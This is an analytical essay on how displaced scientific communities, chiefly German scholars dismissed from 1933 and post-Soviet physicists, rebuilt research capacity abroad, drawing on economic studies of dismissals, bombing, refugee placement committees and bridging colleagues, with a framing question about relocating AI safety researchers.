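# How displaced scientific communities rebuilt elsewhere, and what that implies for relocating AI safety researchers

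## What it means to rebuild a research community

A displaced scientific community is a group of researchers who lose their posts or their workplace together, through dismissal, war, closure or a loss of funding. The twentieth century had several large ones. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (Shiltsev, 2025) estimates that at least 3,000 researchers left Germany, Austria and their satellites because of Nazi policy, and that at least 15,000 left Russia after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Some of these researchers rebuilt their field in a new country, and a few countries rebuilt what they had lost. In other cases, the field shrank for decades or its members drifted into other work.

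In 1936 the Emergency Association of German Scholars in Exile, an aid group founded by refugees, discreetly circulated a list of nearly 1,800 academics who had lost their posts in Germany. Each entry gave the person's career history and their situation at the time. Some had a permanent post abroad, and others had one that would last a few months or a year. Many, especially younger people, were marked "Unpl", for unplaced. *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (Physics Today, 2018) traced the 129 physicists on the list and established where 126 of them first found work outside Germany.

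If every entry had ended with the word "permanent", nearly 1,800 people would have had a livelihood, which was the urgent need. But the physics institutes of Berlin and Göttingen, with their seminars and doctoral students, would still not have existed anywhere else. When the people in a field lose their place of work, what restores the field itself, and not only their livelihoods, and how long does that take?

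AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems. It includes technical research, model testing and the study of how to govern these systems. AI alignment is the part that tries to make them pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The field is small, and much of it is concentrated in a few cities and depends on a few employers and funders. A change in visa rules or in a funder's priorities could force many researchers out of work, or out of the country, at the same time. Some people have therefore proposed spreading researchers across more countries in advance. Whether that would protect or weaken the field depends on what a move destroys and what it leaves intact, and earlier displacements of scientists offer some of the best evidence on both.

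### The parts of research capacity

Research capacity is a place's ability to produce new results and to train people who can keep producing them. Training belongs in the definition because a laboratory of brilliant sixty-year-olds with no students has perhaps a decade left. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) divides the damage that war does to science into the loss of people, the destruction of buildings and equipment, and the loss of contact with colleagues abroad. Money and students should be listed separately, since a community can lose either one while keeping everything else.

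People seem to be the hardest part of a research community to replace. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the Nazi dismissals and wartime bombing, and finds that only the loss of scientists did lasting harm to research output. This doesn't show that equipment hardly matters.

*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) covers about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters that wrecked laboratories in Europe and North America, and pairs each of 244 affected laboratory heads with a similar scientist at another institution. The affected scientists' publications fell by 16 percent on average, and the gap had not closed twenty years later. Scientists who lost only equipment that they could buy again recovered after about two years. Those who lost things they had made themselves, such as instruments, specimens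 or specially bred animals, mostly did not recover, although heads of older laboratories often did by changing their topic. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one scientist had to replace genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

These results are compatible, because Waldinger measured departments and Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. A department can hire somebody else, but that doesn't help the person whose strains burned. How much researchers lose by moving therefore depends on their discipline. An experimental biologist may lose half a career's work, whereas a mathematician mainly loses a library. AI safety researchers are unusual in depending on frontier model access, which is permission to study the strongest AI systems, including unreleased ones, in ways ordinary customers can't. The company that owns a system can withdraw that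 permission.

Outsiders can supply money faster than anything else on the list, and it seems to do the most good where funding is scarcest. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) studies grants that the financier George Soros paid to more than 28,000 scientists shortly after the Soviet Union ended. For scientists near the eligibility cut-off, a grant more than doubled publications, and it induced people to stay in science. Earlier studies of research grants had found negligible effects, and Ganguli attributes the difference to how low funding had fallen in the former Soviet Union.

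Doctoral students depend on their department more than professors do. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) found that the quality of a department's professors strongly affected whether its doctoral students published well and later became professors. *Peer Effects in Science*, another study of the Nazi dismissals, found that established professors' output did not depend on the quality of their departmental colleagues but depended heavily on the quality of their co-authors. A professor's network can survive a move, but a second-year student has hardly any network outside the department. Scattering a department over ten good universities may therefore leave the professors' own work almost intact but end the training that made the department worth saving.

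Finally, a research community needs contact with the rest of its field. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that when the First World War and the boycott that followed cut scientists off from research in other countries, output fell among those who had relied on foreign work. They report that the decline was twice as steep for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Anyone who plans to move a community somewhere remote has to account for this loss, even if every person and instrument arrives safely.

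### Forms a recovery can take

Where displaced communities have recovered, they have done so by a handful of routes:

- Individual placement means finding each displaced researcher a post in an existing institution, usually with a temporary outside grant. British and American committees did this for refugees in the 1930s.
- In a group transplant, a new or reformed institution hires many displaced researchers at once to staff it, as Istanbul's university did in the same decade.
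- A mission laboratory serves one urgent goal, with central funding and staff from many places. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example.
- A visitor institute has few permanent members and many short-term guests.
- Rebuilding at home means restoring the field where the loss happened, with new hires, returning emigrants and newly trained students.
- Paying people to stay means grants or remote fellowships for researchers who remain where they are, so that they neither emigrate nor leave science.

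One person may take several of these routes. Many of the physicists who found university posts in Britain and America in the 1930s later worked on the Manhattan Project. The routes also put different parts of research capacity at risk. Placement gives a chemist a working laboratory and competent colleagues immediately, but it moves one person and usually leaves the students behind. A transplant can keep a group together and start teaching at once, though it may be far from the rest of the field. Paying people to stay preserves the most capacity for the least money, but it doesn't help someone whose life is in danger.

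### The four dates

These cases differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of milestones. For each community, it helps to establish when the break or arrival came, when its members first had paid posts and a workplace, when they held their first regular seminar or produced a notable result, and when the first researchers they trained locally took up posts of their own.

Rebuilding time is counted from the break for a community that stays put and from arrival for one that emigrates. The choice of starting point can change the result a good deal. Gertrud Kornfeld, a photochemist at the University of Berlin in 1933, looked for a position in England without success, went to Vienna on a fellowship and only then reached the United States. Counting from arrival measures how well the host institution did, while counting from the break also includes the moves and failed searches that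 the researcher went through first.

Displaced researchers need paid posts and a workplace to be staff rather than guests. A researcher whose grant runs out in six months spends part of that time looking for the next one, and cannot commit to building an instrument or taking on a doctoral student.

A regular seminar shows that people are working together, and a notable result shows that their work is good. The result is easier to misread, because a newcomer's first celebrated paper may rest on years of work done before the move. Such a paper shows the capacity of the place the newcomer left.

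Hiring a famous researcher is also not enough to establish a school. If that person retires or accepts a better offer, the institution is back where it started unless somebody trained there can carry on. This is why the yardstick extends to the first local students with posts of their own. Patent data support waiting that long. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares American patenting in the chemical fields of refugee professors with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the refugees' fields. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive; the increase came from newcomers, most of whom had never before patented in any of the 166 classes of invention in the data. People who had patented jointly with the refugees became especially active after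 1940 and continued to patent through the 1950s. Counting only the refugees' own first successes would have missed most of this activity.

The dates measure only how fast a community rebuilt. A community that places three students in its tenth year gets the same date as one that places thirty, so size and quality need separate attention in every case.

### Why the success stories mislead

Histories of displaced scientists suffer from survivorship bias because failures tend to drop out of the record. Flourishing institutes get anniversary volumes, while little is written about a seminar that folded after two winters. Individual careers are recorded just as unevenly. By Shiltsev's figures, roughly half of Russia's researchers left the profession during the 1990s and 2000s, around 45 percent stayed active in their fields, and about 5 percent emigrated for good. Readers abroad are likely to know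 the careers of the émigrés, who include people with chairs in America and leading roles in large experiments, but a history of those careers alone would leave out about 95 percent of the researchers.

Selection is a separate problem even when the records are complete, because the refugees who found posts were often the strongest to begin with. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) presents a census of 1,370 academics of Jewish origin, both obscure and famous, whom German institutions dismissed. By the beginning of 1939, 74 percent had emigrated. Those in the top tenth of their subject by reputation were about 11 percentage points more likely to have left than those in the bottom half, with other characteristics held equal. Reputation here means entries in biographical and bibliographical reference works. A count of recent publications predicted very little, so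 renown may have helped academics leave more than output did. If such people then did well in Cambridge or New York, their success can't all be credited to the host university, since they might have done well anywhere.

Selection can also make success look smaller than it was, so marking down the success stories a little is not always the right correction. Moser and colleagues point out that British universities were keen to employ the most prominent of the dismissed chemists, and that anti-Semitic hiring kept refugees out of some of the most promising fields in America. The chemical firm Du Pont, for example, turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish. Selection of this kind would make the 31 percent figure too low.

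Economists deal with this by looking for a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that sorts people into groups almost as a lottery would. If chance decided who suffered a loss, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the loss and not to a talent that one group already had. David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the 2021 prize in economic sciences for work on the method. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), credited them with clarifying which conclusions about cause and effect natural experiments can support.

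The laboratory fires are a natural experiment because fires do not single out weak scientists. The cut-off in the Soros programme is another, because scientists just above and just below a line in an eligibility formula are much alike. The German law of April 1933 provided a third. It temporarily exempted Jewish civil servants who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Most of them kept their positions until the racial laws of 1935. Front-line service has little to do with being a good physicist, so Becker and colleagues could use the timing of dismissals to test whether early emigrants helped former colleagues to follow them.

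Moser and colleagues corrected their estimate in a similar way. They used the pre-1933 specialities of all the dismissed chemists, including those who didn't move to America, to predict which American fields would gain. The chemists had not chosen those specialities based on what would flourish in America after 1933. With this correction, the estimated increase in patenting rose from 31 to 71 percent.

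None of this carries over easily to institutions. Displaced communities were never randomly assigned to visitor institutes or mission laboratories, because patrons chose whom to support and scientists chose among patrons when they could. Comparisons between these designs therefore rely on a small number of cases and on histories in which the survivors left the best records. The evidence on what a department loses when its people leave is much firmer, because the dismissals that began in 1933 removed much of the staff of some German departments and left others in the same system almost untouched.

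## German science departments after the dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazis took power, the German government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. The law applied to most German professors because they were civil servants, and further ordinances extended it to other university employees. Paragraph 3 forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" to retire, but exempted certain long-serving officials, front-line veterans and relatives of the war dead. Paragraph 4 allowed the government to dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty to the new state.

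Under a decree on how to apply the law, one Jewish parent or grandparent was enough for dismissal, and every member of the Communist Party had to be dismissed. Christians with a Jewish grandparent therefore lost their posts too, and many had colleagues who had never known about the grandparent. Some exempted scholars resigned before the exemption ended. James Franck and Fritz Haber, Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry, did so in 1933. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the government applied the law to Austrian universities as well.

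An early count, from 1937, found 1,111 dismissals in the first two years, about 15 percent of Germany's 7,266 university researchers. Jews made up about 0.7 percent of the German population. The economist Fabian Waldinger, whose three studies of the dismissals provide most of the evidence here, looked at physics, chemistry and mathematics. In a 2012 draft of *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger compared the dismissed scientists' share of the staff with their share of the work:

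| Field | Share of scientists dismissed, 1933–1940 | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The 2009 draft of *Peer Effects in Science*, also by Waldinger, gives losses of 13.6 percent in physics, 13.1 percent in chemistry and 18.3 percent in mathematics. These figures differ somewhat from those above because the draft stops at 1934 and leaves out Austria. The historian Ute Deichmann, using a broader definition, put the loss in chemistry at about 24 percent.

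Based on the shares in the table, the average dismissed physicist had about ten times as many citations as the average physicist who kept a post. In chemistry the ratio was a little under two. A few very famous people probably account for much of the gap in physics, since those dismissed included Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Eleven of those dismissed across the three fields had won a Nobel Prize or would later win one. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found posts at foreign universities. Very few stayed in Germany, and most of those who did died in concentration camps or by suicide.

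### Losing people and losing buildings

The dismissals hit some departments far harder than others, even within one university. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians and almost 10 percent of its chemists, but no physicists. All three departments then went through the same dictatorship and war. If the mathematicians' output fell and the physicists' didn't, the dismissals are a likely explanation.

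Allied bombing similarly damaged some departments' buildings and spared others. The Royal Air Force flew mostly at night to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and only about a fifth of its bombers came within five miles of their target. A raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities. From late 1940 the air force attacked town centres, where many universities stood, but whether a bomb hit the chemistry institute or the law faculty was largely chance.

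Waldinger compiled a list of every scientist in the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of German and Austrian universities in seven years: 1926, 1931, 1940, 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980. He matched the scientists to their papers in top journals and to the citations those papers received. University archivists helped him find out how much of each department the bombs had destroyed. He then estimated an equation that, in simplified notation, looks like this:

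Output(d, t) = a + b(t) × Dismissed(d) + c(t) × Destroyed(d) + Department(d) + Year(t) + error(d, t)

Here d is a department and t is one of the seven years. Dismissed(d) is the percentage of its scientists the department lost between 1933 and 1940, and Destroyed(d) is the percentage of its buildings it lost between 1942 and 1945. Department(d) is a fixed amount for each department, which accounts for some having always been better than others. Year(t) is a fixed amount for each year, which accounts for anything that affected all departments equally, such as the war itself. The constant a sets the general level, and the error term captures the remaining variation.

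b(t) measures how far output in year t had fallen, relative to a baseline year, for each percentage point of scientists lost, and c(t) measures the same for buildings. Because each year has its own value, we can distinguish a temporary setback from a lasting one. If departments recover from the dismissals, b(t) returns to zero.

In the 2016 article, Waldinger reported that losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ from one another. If their output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 would put a mid-ranked department below about 58 percent of the others. In Waldinger's equation, output falls in proportion to the share of scientists lost, so the losses among Heidelberg's mathematicians imply a fall of about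 1.2 standard deviations, enough to put a mid-ranked department in the bottom eighth.

According to the published abstract, only the dismissals had a lasting effect; the dates below come from the draft. The departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the law. Those that had lost buildings had caught up by 1961, but they may have done so earlier, since Waldinger had no data between 1950 and 1961. By 1970 the bombed departments were slightly ahead, perhaps because they had moved into newer buildings, although this lead was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

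Waldinger's results held when he excluded East German and Austrian universities, accounted for the different occupation zones, and accounted for bomb damage to the surrounding city. He also checked whether the bombs had killed scientists as well as wrecking laboratories, which would have blurred the comparison. Scientists in heavily bombed departments were no more likely than those elsewhere to disappear from the records between 1940 and 1950.

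Great departments rarely stay great for fifty years. Many of the departments with the most to lose in 1933 were near their peak, and some would have declined even without the dismissals. With only two observations before 1933, in 1926 and 1931, it is hard to tell where a department was heading.

In the draft, Waldinger also calculates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output by 9,576 papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980, or about a third. He calculates that bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers, or 5.7 percent, between 1944 and 1980. The dismissed scientists themselves published 1,181 top-journal papers between 1933 and 1980. If these figures are right, the departments lost about eight times as many papers as the dismissed scientists published.

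It would be a mistake to read 9,576 as the loss to German science as a whole.

The equation measures how far the affected departments fell behind the unaffected ones. If a promising physicist who would have gone to Göttingen took a chair at an unaffected university instead, Germany would lose nothing, but the gap between the two departments would grow by both Göttingen's loss and the other's gain. Waldinger's 2009 draft of *Peer Effects in Science* cites quantitative work suggesting that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States. The losses to departments are much better established than the total loss to Germany.

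### Why the loss lasted

A lecturer who was 30 in 1933 turned 77 in 1980. By then, hardly anyone who had witnessed the dismissals was still working, so a gap in 1980 must come from the people departments hired after the dismissals.

Waldinger found that the affected departments shrank, but their smaller size explained only part of the decline. The quality of the scientists they hired also fell and stayed lower, and it fell most where the government had dismissed the best people. In the 2012 draft, losing one scientist from the top 5 percent lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing a scientist of any rank. The published abstract gives no figure for this effect, but it gives the same explanation, that star scientists matter so much because they attract other successful scientists.

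The figure of 0.2 appears both for the loss of one scientist and for the loss of 10 percent of a department, and the two are consistent. Germany had fewer than 400 university physicists in 1931, spread over 33 universities, so a typical department had about a dozen, and one departure was close to a tenth of the staff.

A lack of money doesn't seem to explain the poorer hiring. German research funding and the number of scientists both rose steeply after the war, as Waldinger's data also show, and the bombed departments evidently found the money to rebuild. But losing a star could lead to worse appointments decades later in several ways. Ambitious young scientists may have preferred to work elsewhere. The professors who remained may have been worse at recognising talent, or less willing to hire people better than themselves. Each weak appointment then adds another weak judge to the next hiring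 committee. The fall in the quality of hires is compatible with all of these explanations, which call for different remedies.

### The colleagues and students who remained

Waldinger tested whether the remaining professors also became less productive after losing the people who read their drafts, spotted their mistakes and told them about new results. He followed individual physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared those in departments that had lost colleagues with those in departments that had not.

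Waldinger found no difference that he could attribute to the missing colleagues, even when he narrowed the comparison to people in the same speciality, such as theoretical physicists in one department. *Peer Effects in Science*, published in 2012, concludes that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers. A dismissal might also have helped those who stayed, by freeing money or a better post, and so hidden a real loss. Waldinger looked for changes in funding and incentives and judged that they were unlikely to explain the result. The data stop five years after the law, which is too soon to detect a gradual decline in a professor's ideas.

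Losing a co-author of average quality, by contrast, reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, according to the 2009 draft. Former co-authors who had not written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years showed no decline. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for a comparison. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention co-authors, so these percentages are less well supported than the finding about departments. However, they are close to the 5 to 10 percent fall in co-authors' output that other economists found after prolific life scientists died in more recent decades.

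Many co-authors worked at different universities, so the dismissals in Göttingen could hurt a physicist in a department that had lost nobody. This makes the damage look smaller in any comparison between departments. Talented recruits who went to untouched universities bias the comparison in the opposite direction, and these figures don't show which bias is larger.

Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) measured how much the loss of professors harmed doctoral students in mathematics. It estimated that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation increases a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10, and of ever being cited by 16. It also adds 6.3 citations over the student's lifetime. The dismissals lowered all four. *A lesson from history* (Times Higher Education, 2010) reported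 that the students of highly cited professors suffered most.

These studies seem hard to reconcile, because they find that departments suffered for half a century even though the professors who remained were as productive as before.

Suppose ten physicists publish 30 papers in a few years. One star writes 12, and the other nine write two each. When the government dismisses the star, the total drops to 18. A replacement who writes two papers brings it up to 20. Over the next 25 years the nine retire. If the star had stayed, the department could have attracted successors who wrote three papers each, but instead it gets people who write two. The total stays at 20, even though none of the physicists became less productive.

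The mathematician David Hilbert stayed in Göttingen after the dismissals. According to one story, a Nazi official asked him how mathematics was doing there without its Jews, and he answered, "There is no mathematics in Göttingen anymore." His answer fits Waldinger's results well as a description of the department, even if the mathematicians who remained were proving as many theorems as before.

Worse training for students may partly explain why hiring suffered. Someone who began a doctorate in 1932 would have been a candidate for a chair around 1950, and a worse-trained cohort meant fewer good candidates. But German universities hired from one another, so a shortage of candidates would have hurt every department to some extent. The shortage can't easily explain why the departments with dismissals did worse than the rest.

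### How far the German case carries

All of this evidence comes from one university system, which went through a dictatorship, a world war and the division of the country. Departments could not fill most of the vacant posts immediately. A university in an open country could have advertised them abroad, so recovery elsewhere might be faster. The cause of the loss may also matter. A scientist choosing between two German departments in 1950 might have avoided the one that had lost half its members to persecution, particularly if some of the people who benefited were still there. A department that loses people because a grant ends doesn't have that reputation.

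The measure of output, papers and citations in top journals, also leaves out textbooks, instruments, industrial chemistry and most teaching. Waldinger argued that research in the 1930s nevertheless resembled research today, with refereed journals, conferences and scientists who moved often between universities. They had no email but wrote to each other constantly.

The comparison between losing scientists and losing buildings probably applies least to science today. Waldinger (2012) warned in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* that science now relies far more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. In 2011 prices, damage claims came to about $300,000 for the University of Cologne's Chemical Institute, which an air raid had severely damaged, and a little over $800,000 for the Institute of Applied Physics. A single modern instrument can cost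 more than that. Waldinger also had no consistent records of what the laboratories contained, so he measured the destruction of buildings and not the loss of particular instruments. His estimates for the three fields were too similar to tell apart, possibly because each field alone had too few departments, although one would expect bombing to affect chemists more than mathematicians.

Waldinger's evidence is about universities losing excellent scientists, but he suggested that a university wanting to raise its output might do well to spend money on attracting them. That is plausible, though the gain from hiring a professor may not match the loss when one leaves. A professor who has spent twenty years in Göttingen has built up students, seminars and a reputation partly tied to the place. After moving, the professor has to start much of that again, and good people may or may not follow.

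### Dating the recovery

The four dates are hard to apply to these departments because most of them never stopped working, so by those milestones they had hardly anything to recover from. The break came on 7 April 1933, or in 1938 for Austria. The scientists who remained kept their salaries and, until the bombing, their laboratories, so they did not have to wait for paid posts and a workplace. Seminars continued, and universities went on awarding doctorates to people who later became professors.

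Waldinger found that, on average, departments that lost buildings between 1942 and 1945 had recovered by 1961, at most 19 years later, while departments that lost scientists had still not recovered after 47 years, when the data end. Some places did much better, including Bonn, where mathematicians built a new international centre after the war.

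## Refugee scholars placed one by one in Britain and the United States

The scholars whom German universities dismissed in 1933 had to look for work abroad during the Depression, when many American academics had no secure job either. Three organisations formed within a few months to help them. The organisations usually placed scholars one at a time, and hoped that each host university would keep its newcomer when the outside money ran out.

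In London, the economist William Beveridge founded the Academic Assistance Council, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford as its president. Professors at the London School of Economics, which Beveridge directed, gave up part of their salaries to pay for temporary posts. In New York, Stephen Duggan, who ran an institute for international student exchange, led the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars. The refugees had their own organisation in Zurich, the Notgemeinschaft (emergency association), which compiled the 1936 list of displaced scholars.

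Much of the money came from wealthy individuals, Jewish charities and large foundations, above all the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis*, Malherek (2019) describes how Kotschnig, an Austrian political scientist, travelled between the committees, updated their lists and negotiated with the foundations. Kotschnig thought only about half of the roughly 1,200 dismissed scholars were worth placing, and committee officers generally agreed.

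The leaders in London and New York expected the crisis in Germany to be short. They also feared resentment from unemployed academics at home, so they insisted that each refugee held an extra post that no local candidate would otherwise have had.

### How a grant worked

A grant from the Emergency Committee went through roughly these steps:

1. A scholar asked the committee for help. The staff opened a file, which might come to hold a curriculum vitae, letters from colleagues, notes of an interview, and American officials' opinions of the scholar's teaching and personality.
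2. A college or university agreed to take the scholar. This was essential because, according to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*, the committee gave its grants to institutions and not to the scholars themselves.
3. The committee's executive members decided whether to support the appointment.
4. The university gave the scholar an "honorary chair" for two or three years, with the salary coming from outside. The Rockefeller Foundation typically paid half of a refugee's salary, and the committee or another donor could supply the rest.
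5. When the grant ended, the university could take over the salary, ask for an extension or let the scholar go.

Under the committee's 1933 terms, a university risked almost nothing because it provided only a title and a place to work for a limited time, and could decide later whether it wanted more. By 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation wanted a firmer promise. The conditions of its emergency programme that year included an assured teaching post for at least two years, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The visa rules also required such a post, and it reduced the risk that the foundation would have to support the same person again.

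The method was cheap. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation* reports that the Rockefeller Foundation spent $532,181 on 151 scholars from 1933 to 1936, or about $3,500 each. Most of them found permanent posts in their new countries.

Other groups of refugees did less well. Verhaegh, in *American Philosophy and the Intellectual Migration*, lists 178 philosophers who fled to the United States. About 86 percent had a connection with at least one American college or university, but relatively few ever got tenure. The difference is partly because the foundation chose its scholars carefully, while Verhaegh tried to list everyone. Philosophers also faced an unusually bad job market, because students in the Depression were choosing more practical subjects.

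Grant rules that protected young American mathematicians from competition also kept out young refugees. Siegmund-Schultze (2015), in *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Mathematical Emigration between World Wars*, explains that candidates for grants from the foundation or the committee usually had to be between 30 and 60 and to have held a regular academic post within the previous two years. A 26-year-old with a new doctorate, who would have competed directly with young Americans, did not fit these criteria. Yet the dismissals in Germany had hurt doctoral students much more than established professors, so the generation most in need of a new department got the least help from the grants.

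The foundation's officers sometimes turned away remarkable people under such rules. In 1941 they declined to help Laurent Schwartz, a young French mathematician who had no doctorate yet, although they had heard him described as one of the most brilliant of his generation. Schwartz survived the occupation under a false name and later became famous for the theory of distributions, which extends calculus to objects too irregular to be ordinary functions.

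### Applicants without a grant

About 6,000 scholars and other professionals from Europe asked the Emergency Committee for help during its twelve years. The committee helped 335 of them, or under 6 percent, according to the New York Public Library. Malherek gives a lower figure, 288 placements, perhaps because it leaves out the fellowships the committee later awarded, mainly to artists and writers.

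Laurel Leff, a journalism professor who has studied the files, notes in Northeastern University's *Professors uncover lost stories of WWII refugee-scholars* that some of the other 94 percent of applicants found work without the committee, went to different countries, or came on ordinary visas. Becker and colleagues found that 81 percent of the Jewish academics dismissed in Germany had emigrated by January 1945 and that 94 percent escaped the Holocaust.

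For scholars still in Europe after the fall of France, a grant often came too late. The Rockefeller Foundation awarded 89 grants in its 1940 programme, but only 52 recipients reached the United States and took up posts. Another six spent part of their travel money but never got out of Europe, and the foundation cancelled the remaining 31 grants because the scholar couldn't leave or declined the offer. The logician Kurt Grelling was in a camp in southern France when the New School for Social Research in New York offered him a post in January 1941. He couldn't take it up, most likely because of American entry rules, and the Nazis murdered him and his wife at Auschwitz in 1942.

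American law gave universities unusual power over who could escape. A 1924 act limited the number of immigrants from each country but set no limit on "non-quota" visas for foreign professors with an American job offer. Even so, only 944 professors entered on these visas between 1933 and 1941, not counting their families.

Leff argues in *Well Worth Saving* that universities could have used the exemption far more and often chose not to. Of the eight competent but not famous academics Leff follows, only one got both a teaching offer and a non-quota visa. According to The Nation's review, *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*, Leff concludes that a scholar needed to be "world-class and well connected", neither too young nor too old, politically moderate and not too Jewish. Harvard's president, James Conant, thought that "a deluge of medium and good men of the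 Jewish race" in scientific posts would do a lot of harm. Kotschnig, touring American campuses in 1936, received a request for scholars who were "only remotely Jewish".

A refusal by one university was not always decisive. In 1940 the president of Dartmouth College wanted an economic historian who was not "obviously Jewish", which ruled out Marc Bloch, one of the leading historians in France. Bloch still received an invitation under the Rockefeller programme that October. By the following April, he, his wife and four of their six children had American visas. The visas for the two eldest had not arrived, and a new French law then prevented the elder sons from leaving. Bloch stayed with them and joined the Resistance, and the Gestapo shot him in 1944.

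The Northeastern researchers identified 80 women scientists and mathematicians among the committee's applicants, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that only four succeeded. That 5 percent rate is close to the rate for all applicants, but the numbers are too small for a firm comparison. Much of the women's disadvantage arose before they applied. The zoologist Leonore Brecher and the physicist Marie Anna Schirmann held junior posts because their universities had refused them, as women, the qualification needed for a permanent post, and American institutions then counted the junior posts against them.

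### Bridging colleagues

A bridging colleague is an early emigrant who links former colleagues to employers in the new country. Richard Courant, who had led mathematics at Göttingen, left in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He received dozens of requests for help, even while he was still looking for a permanent job.

Fritz John, a former assistant at Göttingen, was one of the people Courant helped. Courant recommended him "in the strongest possible way" and secured him a temporary position at Cambridge. When John's grant from the Academic Assistance Council was about to run out, which would have left him and his sick wife almost destitute, Courant helped him get an appointment at the University of Kentucky. The Rockefeller Foundation supported John from 1935 to 1937, although he was only 25 when the support began. Courant later brought him to New York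 University.

John was also a very good mathematician, and somebody else might have hired him. People with well-placed friends tend to differ from others in many ways, so a higher emigration rate among them wouldn't show that the friends caused it. Becker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the friends from those other differences.

They traced where 1,327 dismissed Jewish academics were on 1 January of each year that mattered to the analysis. For every academic, they counted the Jewish colleagues who had worked in the same subject and city at some point between 1929 and 1933, and then how many of those colleagues were abroad by January 1935. The average academic had 11 such ties to early emigrants. In simplified form, the equation they estimated is:

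Emigrated(i) = a + b × Ties(i) + c × LeftEarly(i) + Controls(i) + error(i)

Here i is one academic, and Emigrated(i) is 1 if that person was abroad by January 1939 and 0 otherwise. Ties(i) is the number of early emigrants among the academic's former colleagues, and LeftEarly(i) indicates whether the academic had also left by 1935. The controls include age, rank, languages, experience abroad and where the person had worked since 1929. Controlling for workplace means the comparison is mostly between people from the same departments who had overlapped with slightly different colleagues. For example, the mathematician Stefan Cohn-Vossen moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and was among the early emigrants. A mathematician who joined Göttingen before that move had one more tie to an early emigrant than one who joined after it.

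Differences between scholars could still distort the estimate, because a sought-after scholar might have collected more ties by working in several departments and also found it easier to leave. Becker et al. therefore used the dates when each academic's colleagues were dismissed. Because of the exemptions that lasted until 1935, one physicist might have had many colleagues who lost their posts at once, while another had colleagues who kept theirs for two more years. Each additional colleague dismissed in 1933 or 1934 meant about 0.6 more colleagues abroad by January 1935. Becker et al. estimated b using only the variation in ties that these dates predicted. They counted exempt scholars who resigned, such as James Franck, as late dismissals because resigning was the scholars' own choice.

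Ten more ties to early emigrants raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points, about as much as having worked abroad before 1933. The effect was still there in 1945. As a check, the researchers kept everyone's moves between cities but assigned them to different subjects, creating 1,000 sets of false colleagues. None produced an effect as large as the real one.

The average hides large differences between kinds of tie and fields:

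| Ten more ties to early emigrants | Rise in the chance of emigrating by 1939 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All academics | 5.0 |
| Ties to people who were still colleagues in 1933 | 9.7 |
| Ties to people who had stopped being colleagues by then | 5.0 |
| Academics in natural sciences and medicine | 3.5 |
| Academics in social sciences and humanities | 14.8 |
| Subjects with frequent, shorter publications | 3.1 |
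| Subjects with fewer, longer publications | 21.5 |

Recent ties counted about twice as much as older ones, even though colleagues with older ties had often parted only a year or two before. Early emigrants may have known less about the current work of people they no longer saw. They may also have been able to ask for only a limited number of favours. Courant wrote so many letters for the mathematician Kurt Friedrichs that another refugee, Hans Lewy, worried they might endanger Courant's own position.

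The differences between fields suggest that a bridging colleague mainly contributed information. American and British scientists read German journals and could judge a chemist from a list of papers. They had less evidence for judging a historian who had published two books in German. Mathematicians also publish fewer, longer works, which may be why Courant's opinion mattered so much. When a Rockefeller officer asked about Gábor Szegő, Courant gave information that could not be found in a publication list. He ranked Szegő below Hermann Weyl and Emil Artin but level with George Pólya, and added that he was an excellent lecturer.

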